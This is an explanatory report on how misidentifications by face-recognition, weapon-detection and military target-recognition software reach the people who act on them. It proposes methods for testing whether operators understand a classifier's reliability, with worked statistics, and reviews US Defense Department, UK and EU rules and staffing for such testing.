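The report warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. Williams's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union say his picture, from an old driving licence, ranked only ninth among the candidates. The detective therefore received the warning but not the other candidates, which would have shown how weak the match was.

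This is the clearest documented example of unreported uncertainty. The score was lost when one official passed the result to another, just as the 0.25 for "bus" was lost before the result reached the commander in the drone example. Reporting the score might not have prevented the arrest. A similarity score is not the chance that two pictures show the same person, and its meaning depends on how many faces the software has searched. If software wrongly matched only one stranger in a million, a search of 49 million photographs would still produce about 49 false matches.

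Detroit police did look for confirmation, but their method was poor. They showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face recognition match and a similar line-up, this time with the victim as the witness. Neither line-up was an independent test, because the software had selected someone who looked like the suspect, and a witness was likely to choose that person, guilty or not.

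James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated at a public meeting in June 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it alone. His figure was offhand and not measured, but it shows that senior officers knew most leads were wrong and had reason to be careful. In 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

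Other forces have treated matches as more certain than the software suggested. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer of The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. They obtained detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people identified by the software when there was no independent evidence against them. In one report, police called an unconfirmed result a "100% match".

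Some police used face recognition without a minimum confidence threshold for matches. Amazon recommended that police using its service accept only matches of at least 99% confidence. In 2019, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a well-known customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold. This is dangerous when officers assume the first face on the list is the right person, though it is defensible if they treat every result as a tip to investigate.

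### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a teenager named Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's security cameras used Omnilert software to detect guns, and it flagged his crumpled crisp packet as a gun. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They searched him, found no weapon and showed him the picture that had caused the alert.

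Two groups of people had checked the picture before the police came. Omnilert said its reviewers had verified what appeared to be a firearm and passed the picture to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team decided there was no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local station for help.

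The software and Omnilert's reviewers were wrong, but the safety team caught the mistake in time. Their decision did not reach the person about to act. The officers who confronted Allen were responding to a report of someone with a weapon, and may not have known that the report began with an uncertain detection by software, let alone that the safety team had already rejected it.

The published accounts give no confidence score, so they don't show whether the software was unsure or overconfident. The important missing information was the result of a human review. The case therefore falls outside the three faults, although the effect was the same as with unreported uncertainty. A better classifier would have made such an alert less likely, but a simple rule that only the safety team may call the police would have stopped this one from reaching them.

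Omnilert said its system had operated as designed. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also defended it because it had raised an alert for people to check. Both may have described the software accurately. But "a human reviews every alert" is an incomplete description of a safeguard, because it doesn't specify what happens when two reviewers disagree or who hears about it.

### What the cases leave out

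These cases can't show how often target recognition goes wrong. Calculating an error rate requires a count of all the labels or decisions, and a case report covers only one. Unusually, the Patriot inquiries give figures for missiles and sorties. According to Shabibi, even the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms assisted remains classified.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This is a reason to doubt claims that AI has already made strikes more precise, but it doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase. More strikes, looser rules or better reporting of deaths could also explain it. Separating these explanations would require knowing which strikes used Maven.

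The cases also don't show whether software is worse than people. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification that did not involve Maven. Kraus recounts that a member of the Maven team argued the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Nobody can test that claim, but the strike shows that misidentifications would still happen without the software.

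Incident databases can also mislead about AI's role. *Incident 1492*, the AI Incident Database's entry for Minab, says that Maven was "reportedly implicated" and that old target data may have played a part. Yet the database's automatic classification lists AI as the main cause. A researcher who counted entries by that classification would record Minab as an AI failure, although most of the evidence points to a record that people had failed to update.

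Mistakes that an operator catches rarely become public. If the Baltimore County safety team's message had reached the principal, the crisp packet would have been another cancelled alert that nobody outside the school heard about. Similarly, when an analyst sees that a "troop transport" is a bus and deletes the label, there is no victim or lawsuit to make the error public. Published cases therefore can't show how well human review works, because they would look the same whether analysts made a thousand such corrections for each wrongful strike or only two.

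Militaries also investigate some deaths more thoroughly than others. The Tornado and F/A-18 crews belonged to allied forces, and their deaths led to several official studies with published summaries. In the Barisha case, the Pentagon rejected the survivor's account, apparently without contacting him. The thoroughly investigated cases are therefore a poor sample of all cases, and they favour older systems whose failures the military has had time to study.

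Some cases may have no record that AI was involved. Airwars and The Independent investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in Iraq during US air strikes on 2 February 2024. The strikes hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strike had killed a civilian, and an Air Force general signed a letter of condolence to the family.

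When reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a military spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found no indication of its use. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If the records don't show which strikes used AI, the investigation's finding is very weak evidence that this one didn't.

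Airwars has read US assessments of civilian harm, including more than 1,000 that The New York Times obtained, and says none so far has examined the technology used to choose the target. The assessments are meant to decide whether a strike harmed civilians. An assessor can do that without asking whether a person or a program first identified the target, so the question may never come up.

This makes al-Rawi's death impossible to classify. The explosion hit a parked car a few metres from him, so he may have been a bystander to a strike on a correctly identified target. Software may just as well have mislabelled the car, or played no part in the strike. Airwars calls him the first civilian whom a military has apparently admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike, but the admission covers only his death.

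Better records seem feasible. The NGA, which runs much of Project Maven, now uses AI so often that it has a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that notice into the file for each strike, along with the label and its score, investigators could at least tell which strikes to examine. Without the score, they still couldn't tell whether an operator ignored a warning or never received one.

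## How can testers check that operators' understanding matches the system's reliability?

After a strike, investigators can seldom establish what the operator believed about a label. Testers, however, can use vehicles whose identity they already know, ask operators how confident they are in each label, and watch how they act on it. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, write that testing has focused on the technical product's performance and reliability, but not on how the product fits in with its operators, which may affect its performance.

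### Measuring the system first

To check whether an operator is right to expect 85% of labels to be correct, testers need to know how often the labels are correct, and whether the scores are calibrated, in each condition where operators will use the system. For example, three kinds of weather, three distances, two sensors, and day or night make 36 combinations. Collecting 100 labels for each would take 3,600 pictures of vehicles that someone has identified independently.

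Testers normally save effort by trying some combinations of conditions and estimating performance in the rest. The Department of Defense warns in a guidebook that this tends to make machine learning look more predictable than it is, because the method assumes that performance changes smoothly between the tested points. A classifier that does well at one kilometre and at three may still fail at two. The Department therefore expects most such systems to need separate tests of average and worst-case performance. For the worst case, testers search for failures, using the result of each trial to choose the next. This search can't show how often failures will occur in use, because testers deliberately choose conditions likely to cause them.

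According to Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, Patriot's testing before the 2003 invasion of Iraq included a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. But many friendly sorties in the war had features that the Army's tests had not included, so crews could not have learned from the test results how Patriot would treat those aircraft.

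### What each method can and can't find

The CDAO guide proposes examining operators' understanding through knowledge tests, predictions of the system's output, memory probes, observed reliance, surveys and interviews. It recommends combining these methods because each one misses something.

A knowledge test is the easiest check to run. Testers would have found the false belief in the guide's video example by asking, "What does the classifier return when the picture is too poor to identify the vehicle?" But a knowledge test covers only the beliefs testers think to ask about. An operator may also give the right answer in a classroom and forget it when there are 20 labels to review.

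In a prediction test, testers show operators a scene with the label hidden and ask what the software will report and whether it will be right. Someone who expects errors on blurred pictures, but not on clear pictures of unfamiliar vehicles, will show this in their predictions without having to explain it. If the software is right 90% of the time, a person who always predicts a correct label will also be right 90% of the time, even with no understanding of the software. To account for this, testers can score predictions separately for cases where the software's label was right and cases where it was wrong.

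Memory probes test whether operators took in the information on the screen. Testers stop a simulation without warning, blank the display and ask, for example, which vehicles had low scores. But an operator may remember a score of 0.40 without knowing what it means, or may have used it sensibly and then forgotten it. The method also requires a suitable simulator and considerable preparation. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the guide calls for measures of operators' awareness of their surroundings that go beyond self-reports. It advises test planners not to commit to these measures unless they will get the resources.

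Reliance is the behaviour that matters most, and testers measure it by counting how often operators accept a label, reject it or ask for another look. But these counts don't explain the operators' choices. An operator who accepts a wrong label may believe it, may have had no time to check it, or may be following orders. According to the guidebook, a test covers so few situations that one good decision is weak evidence about the next, unless testers also know that the reasons for it were sound.

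Testers can use surveys to ask operators about their understanding. In the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), people rate how much they agree with nine statements about how well they understand a system and how well it performs. As Razin and Alexander explain, surveys capture only what people are consciously aware of. The operator who wrongly expects "I don't know" from the bus classifier could therefore sincerely agree that he understands its limitations. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 surveys of trust in machines, which vary widely in reliability and validity. A short survey can be repeated during a task, while a longer one gives more detail but can tire people and make their answers worse. Also, when operators report less trust in a system, they don't always rely on it correspondingly less.

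Interviews can uncover beliefs that testers didn't think to test. An analyst might mention that she treats a label as confirmed once it has stayed on the screen for a few seconds, although the tracking software would keep it there even if it was wrong. But people often work out their reasons after making a decision, and interviews take too long for testers to question everyone about every decision.

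Suppose two operators accept wrong labels in haze. One passed the knowledge test and predicted that the software would fail there, so more lessons about haze are unlikely to help. Testers should instead look at the workload, the display and the orders. The other operator predicted that the labels would be right, and needs training. If testers had only observed reliance, they would have got the same result for both operators, and a survey might have missed the problem in both.

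Testers lack ready-made tools for some measurements. The Department of Defense notes that the guide calls for new survey scales in several areas. There is also no off-the-shelf way to measure how well a system's explanations work for operators.

### A test, step by step

A test that combines these methods could run as follows.

1. Recruit people like those who will use the system, and give them the training that real users will get. The guide's recommendations rule out engineers, contractors and "golden" crews, meaning picked teams who are better than average. Participants also need enough practice to form expectations of the software before anyone measures those expectations.

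2. Collect recorded scenes of vehicles whose identity is certain, in every condition of interest. The clear and hazy scenes should show the same kinds of vehicle, since otherwise a difference between them could come from the vehicles. Some scenes should contain buses, ambulances and other objects that are missing from the classifier's list.

3. Run the software on all the scenes and save its labels and scores.

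4. Make two sets of scenes. In the ordinary set, labels are wrong about as often as they would be in use. In the error set, about half are wrong. The planted errors should be mistakes that the software really made, because an invented mistake may be too easy to spot and has no genuine score to go with it.

5. Show the ordinary set before the error set, so that a long run of mistakes doesn't make operators unusually wary. Add the rest of the job: radio calls, a queue of other labels, and quiet spells that end in a sudden rush.

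6. For each label, ask, "Out of 100 labels like this one, how many would be right?" Then let the operator accept the label, reject it or request another look, which should take as long as it would in the field.

7. Give no feedback until the end. Afterwards, run the prediction and knowledge tests, hand out the survey, and interview operators about particular labels they got wrong.

The question in step 6 may change the result, because people who have just estimated the chance of an error may think harder before accepting a label. Testers can check this with a second group that makes the same decisions without giving estimates. If that group accepts more wrong labels, its figures are the better guide to ordinary work.

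Razin and Alexander argue that a simulation needs realism suited to the question, and that a rudimentary picture of the surroundings may be enough to study how people and AI work together. The recorded scenes should include real haze, though, because artificial haze might affect the classifier differently. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?* (2024), a report on a workshop at a University of Maryland research laboratory, recommends testing the person and the machine as one system, in a setting that matches the one where they will work.

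### The measures

The simplest measure is the gap between what operators expect and what happens, calculated separately for each condition:

gap = average estimate − share of labels that were right

A positive gap means that operators overrate the system, and a negative one that they underrate it.

Operators can have a gap of zero without knowing which labels to doubt. Testers can measure how well operators tell right labels from wrong ones with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right label received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every right label received a higher estimate than every wrong one.

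For example, an operator might give estimates of 90, 80 and 60 to three right labels, and 70 and 50 to two wrong ones. The right label has the higher estimate in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong label (the exception is 60 and 70), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC doesn't depend on how many of the labels are wrong, provided the errors are of the same kind, so testers can calculate it from the error set. They have to calculate the gap from the ordinary set.

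Reliance is the share of labels that operators accept in each condition. Testers should measure it separately for correct and incorrect labels, because an operator who accepts fewer labels in haze may be rejecting correct ones.

### An experiment with language models

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both how well people's estimates matched a system's accuracy and how well those estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, though they studied text rather than images. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with an answer and an explanation from one of three language models. Participants estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's confidence, which the researchers took from its internal probabilities.

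A group of 122 people read the models' usual explanations. The other 179 read explanations in which the model, on the researchers' instructions, wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), for which lower is better, and the AUC:

| Model | Model's own confidence (ECE / AUC) | People's estimates, usual explanations | People's estimates, wording matched to the model's confidence |
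|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

People given the usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished them fairly well. This is the same problem of unreported uncertainty in a different setting. In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study, Steyvers calls the two shortfalls a "calibration gap" and a "discrimination gap".

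The last column is indirect evidence, because no group of participants saw only matched wording. The researchers took the 179 people's estimates and kept those where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, using cut-offs they had chosen to give good results on the same data. The benefit doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, both still better than with the usual explanations.

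Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their average AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of its confidence. Tests of a system that writes summaries for commanders should therefore vary the length of the summaries as well as their accuracy.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not their answers, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model. An analyst with only a hazy image also lacks the information to correct the system. A test should therefore let operators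 ask for another look, because if they can only accept or reject, a good understanding of the system may not show in the results.

Planting errors can make operators look overconfident when their expectations are right for ordinary use, because the system is wrong more often in the test. In the experiment, Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which meant including many hard ones. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a large sample of 5,000 questions, but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who correctly expected 85% on ordinary questions would have looked 22 points overconfident. This may account for some of the overconfidence in the table, but it can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

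### Clear air and haze

Suppose, with invented figures, that testers show operators 100 labels in clear air and 100 in haze:

| | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that were right | 90 | 55 |
| Operators' average estimate | 85% | 85% |
| Gap | −5 points | +30 points |
| Labels accepted | 92 | 92 |
| Right labels accepted | 84 of 90 | 53 of 55 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 8 of 10 | 39 of 45 |

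Operators slightly underrate the system in clear air and greatly overrate it in haze. Over both conditions together, they expected 85% of the labels to be right and 72.5% were, an average gap of 12.5 points that doesn't describe either condition.

The average gap also depends on how much haze the testers include. If 90% of the labels came from clear air, 86.5% of all labels would be right and the average gap would be only −1.5 points. A report that gave only this average would make the operators appear to understand the system's reliability almost perfectly.

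Operators' reliance on the system has the same fault as their estimates. The system's accuracy falls by 35 points in haze, but operators accept its labels just as often. About 9% of the labels they accept in clear air are wrong, compared with 42% in haze. Their sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, is about 0.7 in both conditions, so a test that measured only sensitivity would not reveal the problem.

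Testers should decide before the test what a well-informed operator would do in each condition, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. Operators' acceptance rates shouldn't simply match the system's accuracy of 90% in clear air and 55% in haze. If operators can't tell which hazy labels are wrong, rejecting 45 of every 100 at random would discard about as many good labels as bad ones. Asking for another look at every hazy label would make more sense. Where firing requires a chance of about 95% that the label is right, even the clear-air labels need further evidence.

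The saved scores help testers find the cause. An average score of 0.57 in haze would suggest that the system's uncertainty didn't reach the operators, because of a problem with the display or the training. An average of 0.86 would suggest that the scores were overconfident, which the developers have to correct.

### How many trials are enough

With 100 labels of which 55 are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be about 10 points higher or lower. This margin follows from the usual formula, where p is the share that were right and n the number of labels:

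margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.10

The 30-point gap in haze is far too large to be due to chance, but the −5-point gap in clear air could be. In clear air, 90 of 100 labels were right, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, and the operators' estimate of 85% might be exactly right. Testers would need four times as many labels to halve the margin of error.

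The margins are wider for wrong labels because there are fewer of them. Operators accepted 8 of the 10 wrong labels in clear air, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. This uncertainty is the main reason to have a separate error set.

Testers can also read too much into a test with no errors. Suppose they show the classifier 60 buses and it never reports a troop transport. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of 60 correct results in a row would still be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The test therefore rules out error rates of 5% or more with 95% confidence, but not rates slightly below that. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 buses without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. Each bus must also be a separate case, because 60 frames from one video of one bus are much closer to a single trial than to 60.

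The same caution applies to people. If 20 operators judge 50 labels each, testers have 1,000 judgements, but an operator who is inclined to trust the software will be so every time. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent judgements the data are worth:

effective number = total judgements / (1 + (judgements per person − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.1, the 1,000 judgements give about as much information as 170 independent ones. Using 50 operators with 20 labels each would keep the total at 1,000 but raise the independent equivalent to about 345, so recruiting more operators is usually better than giving each one more labels.

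A longer session can't always replace a larger group. Steyvers and colleagues calculated calibration error for whole groups because 40 estimates per person were too few to calculate it for each person. An armed force would need many more labels per person to certify each operator than to check whether its training worked on average.

### Errors too rare to test

Operators are harder to test when the software is more accurate, because there are fewer errors for them to catch. If one label in 200 is wrong, a session of 200 labels has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Collecting 50 natural errors would take about 10,000 labels, or 56 hours at 20 seconds per label.

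Planting errors gives testers enough mistakes to study, but it changes the operator's task. An operator who has just seen ten mistakes will look for more, while in the field the last mistake may have been a week ago. A test with planted errors therefore shows what operators can detect when they are alert, which is probably more than they will detect on an ordinary day.

Testers could get closer to ordinary conditions by giving each operator a long run of correct labels with a single planted error near the end. This yields only one useful observation per person, so if half of 60 operators caught the error, the result would have a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. The test takes a lot of staff time for such a rough figure, but it may be worthwhile for the mistake that matters most, such as labelling a bus as a troop transport.

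### Limits that nobody has found

To test what operators know about a system's limits, testers need to know the correct answers. Engineers can write such a test for an aircraft because they know roughly where its performance changes, and its safe range has simple boundaries, such as a maximum altitude. The Department of Defense explains that machine learning failures may instead be scattered among conditions where the system otherwise does well, and that in most cases no theory predicts where. Even when testers find these failures, they are hard to describe concisely to an operator. "Wrong about long vehicles seen from 30 to 38 degrees with the sun behind them" might be accurate, but few people could apply it along with fifty similar warnings.

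Testers can still check whether operators become more cautious when they see something new. They could show an ambulance, or smoke instead of haze, without having mentioned either in the operators' training. If the operators' estimates stay at 85%, they are probably relying on a list of known faults and assuming that the software works everywhere else. If the estimates fall, that is encouraging, but the test covers only novelty that operators can see. A clear picture of an ordinary truck may differ just as much from the classifier's training data in ways that nobody would notice.

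Operators can also be too cautious. If software labels vehicles as accurately in smoke as elsewhere, operators who distrust it in smoke lose some of its benefit. The test should therefore include unfamiliar conditions in which the labels are right.

### Software that changes after the test

An update can make a system more accurate but its operators' understanding of it worse. Suppose the old version labels 900 of 1,000 recorded scenes correctly and the new one labels 940 correctly. The net gain of 40 might come from 80 labels that are newly right and 40 that are newly wrong. Operators have learned from experience to trust the software on those 40 scenes, so these are the errors they are least likely to catch.

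Testers can't repeat a full trial with operators after every update, especially for a system like Maven, which at one point changed about every six days. They can quickly run each new version on the recorded scenes without operators and compare its labels and scores with the previous version's one by one. If the results for a condition have changed by more than a set amount, they retest a small group of operators on that condition alone. The Department of Defense says that when systems keep learning in service, repeat tests have to cover worst-case as well as average performance. The same reasoning applies to updates, because the 40 new errors would not show up in an average that had improved.

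A set of test scenes becomes less useful the more testers reuse it. If developers see which scenes the software gets wrong, they can fix those errors without improving its performance on other scenes, so testers need to keep some scenes secret and add new ones regularly.

Telling operators about an update may not change what they expect of the system. Razin and Alexander note that trust, once established, can persist despite plainly untrustworthy behaviour. They cite research in which people followed robots out of buildings in simulated but believable emergencies, even after seeing the robots make mistakes that would have caused serious injury or death in a real emergency. An operator's signature on the release notes is therefore poor evidence that their expectations have changed.

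### Operators who know it is a test

People in a test know that someone is checking their answers, so some will suspect a trick behind every label and reject more labels than they would at work. Others may take less care than usual, because nobody will die if they are wrong. Testers can't assume that these opposite effects cancel out.

One remedy is to measure operators during ordinary training without telling them which sessions are being measured. Airports go further by inserting artificial images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage while screeners are at work. An armed force could do something similar for analysts who review stored images, but it would have to remove every planted label before sending out a report. The risk would be unacceptable with live targets, because a planted "troop transport" label could lead to a strike.

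ARLIS suggests testing during field exercises and war games, and recording data inside software already in service, which doesn't disturb the operator. Such records can show, for example, that operators accept 92% of labels both in haze and in clear air. They rarely show what the vehicles were, so testers can use them to find suspicious patterns but not to calculate the gap between operators' understanding and the system's reliability.

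### Willingness to use the system

Testers usually tell operators to use the software, since otherwise they might collect too little data. The acceptance rate therefore measures how operators treat the labels when ordered to use the software, but not whether they would choose to turn it on. An operator who accepted 92% of the labels in a test might switch the system off in the field, and one who seemed sceptical might come to depend on it when short of staff.

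To measure operators' willingness to use the software, testers have to offer a real alternative, such as searching the video unaided or asking a second analyst, and include the delay each would cause in the field. They can then count how often operators choose the software in each condition. An operator who uses it in clear air but searches unaided in haze has understood that it is less reliable in haze, whatever they say in a survey.

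First impressions could distort the result. Razin and Alexander cite research in which people did not develop any trust in a system that performed below a threshold of 70% to 85%, depending on the task. An operator who first uses the invented system in haze, where it is right 55% of the time, may give up on it and never learn that it is right 90% of the time in clear air. An operator who starts in clear air may continue to trust it in haze. Testers should therefore vary the order of the conditions between operators, and offer the choice again after several weeks of use.

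## Do armed forces require such tests and carry them out?

The US Department of Defense requires testers to examine whether users can predict and interpret an AI system, but neither of its two main binding documents requires them to check whether operators know how uncertain a label is. Little is public about how often anyone tests operators' understanding at all.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's rules for weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, identify and rank them first. An armed drone that labels a bus and waits for its operator to approve the shot is therefore semi-autonomous.

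Both kinds of weapon must have an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives "transparent feedback on system status". The armed services must certify that they have trained their operators. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions.

In the directive, "system status" could include the classifier's score for a vehicle, or it could mean only that the camera is working. The directive doesn't mention confidence scores, and it doesn't require operators to pass a test showing that they understand the system's limits.

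Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. At the second review, the officials must verify that the interface and training have been shown to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Semi-autonomous weapons and some defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

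The armed drone in the bus example would therefore be exempt from the review, although its safety depends heavily on the operator's judgement. The exemption makes sense if a person who selects each target is a reliable safeguard, which is doubtful when the person can't tell a good label from a poor one.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" also has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In 2016, American diplomats told the United Nations that the right level depends on the situation. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a crew under missile attack can't deliberate like an analyst with an hour to spare. But that flexibility makes it hard to say when a system has failed the standard.

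The directive may already have changed. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it yearly after that. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

### Manual 5000.101

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), comes closer to requiring a test of operators' understanding. It took effect in December 2024 and covers operational testing, in which typical users try a system in realistic conditions. It applies to AI systems in general, not just weapons. As issued, it requires evaluators to consider, among other things:

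- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was expected to handle
- whether users have confidence in the system and can interpret its decisions
- whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it
- whether their instructions and other resources are good enough

Serious testing of the requirement about prediction should reveal when an operator wrongly expects a classifier to return "I don't know". Test plans must also include a strategy for evaluating how people and the system work together. Testers must keep their own data set, separate from the developers', that includes examples unlike those used in training.

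The manual sets no pass mark for any of this. It gives accuracy, precision and recall as example measures for the test plan, and lets testers add others to suit the mission. Calibration isn't among the examples, so a team could follow the manual without comparing the system's confidence scores with how often it is correct.

It also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, which matters because language models now summarise detections for commanders. In September 2026, three Democratic senators asked for an investigation into a report that US forces had called off an interdiction because of false, possibly AI-generated intelligence. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently confirm the report.

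The two documents leave different gaps, depending on how the "troop transport" label reaches the person who decides. The table assumes that the department bought the software through its normal acquisition system:

| Use of the software | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| An armed drone labels the bus and an operator approves the shot | Applies, without the senior review | Applies |
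| An armed drone selects and attacks vehicles by itself | Applies, with the senior review | Applies |
| An unarmed drone films the bus and an analyst passes on the label | Probably doesn't apply | Applies |
| A language model summarises the labels for a commander | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply to the language model |

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, but it is hard to say whether that exclusion covers software that supplies information for a strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

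The manual may change too. The White House memorandum required the department to bring its related policies into line and to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. It also required a curriculum to teach staff about AI's capabilities and limitations.

### Advice on how to test

The CDAO guide with the school bus examples covers operators' understanding in much more detail than either binding document, but it is only advice. The developmental testing guidebook of February 2025 repeats the guide's recommendations for tests done during a system's development, which makes them more visible to testers but not compulsory.

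The binding manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict the system's behavior, and the optional guide explains how they might do this. A team in a hurry could give operators a short survey, report that most of them found the software predictable, and argue that it had met the requirement. The survey could easily miss that operators trust the software too much in haze. A strict evaluator could reject it, because the manual requires testers to evaluate predictability across all the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

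There are good reasons not to make one method compulsory. For instance, a memory probe that suits an analyst at a desk may be useless for a soldier with a rifle. But the department could require a result without prescribing the method, such as a comparison in every test report between the accuracy operators expect and the system's actual accuracy in each important condition.

### British and European rules

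The UK's main rules are in JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence. Under understanding, one of the five ethical principles it builds on, the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must plan how those people will gain that understanding. "Outputs" fits the bus example better than "system status" does, but "appropriately" is as vague as its American counterpart. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reviews progress since 2024 in implementing the policy.

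The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. For high-risk civilian uses, which include many police uses of face recognition, it requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias.

### The people to do the work

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued Manual 5000.101. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office's staff cut by about half, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The armed services have their own agencies to run operational tests, so the cut doesn't stop testing, but it leaves fewer people to check test plans and to challenge a service that wants to skip the difficult parts. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense as a whole lost about 10%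 of its civilian staff in 2025 but did not consistently analyse how this affected its readiness.

The CDAO, which writes guidance on testing AI, has also lost some of its independence. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 it moved under the department's research and engineering chief. Some analysts warned that this could sideline it. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying the move let the office work faster and concentrate on delivering AI. Both could be right, since an office can deliver software faster and still have less influence when it wants to hold something back.

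On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the department carries out its responsible AI policy. Military Times reported that the CDAO's responsible AI division had only three staff for its ten authorised posts in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI strategy were incomplete.

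The Pentagon's responsible AI council, which was supposed to help different parts of the department solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that during this time they ran into difficulties that more cooperation could have eased. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the council could help resolve problems such as differing interpretations of the guidance.

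GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, whose purposes included identifying targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives three of the results:

| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets | 4 |
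| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The answer from the six who had identified risks is not necessarily worrying, because a careful team should find some. The other two answers are more worrying. Testers normally check a system against its requirements, so they may never test something the requirements leave out. Without monitoring, people may not notice when a system loses its calibration in the field.

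The survey can't show how common these problems are. GAO selected the ten projects from a department that had reported 378 uses of AI, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The answers also concern responsible AI in general, so a project could follow every tenet and still have operators who misread its labels.

The six tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not formal rules, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR. Weapons are a partial exception because Directive 3000.09 requires their AI to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy and its older ethical principles, one of which calls for relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology.

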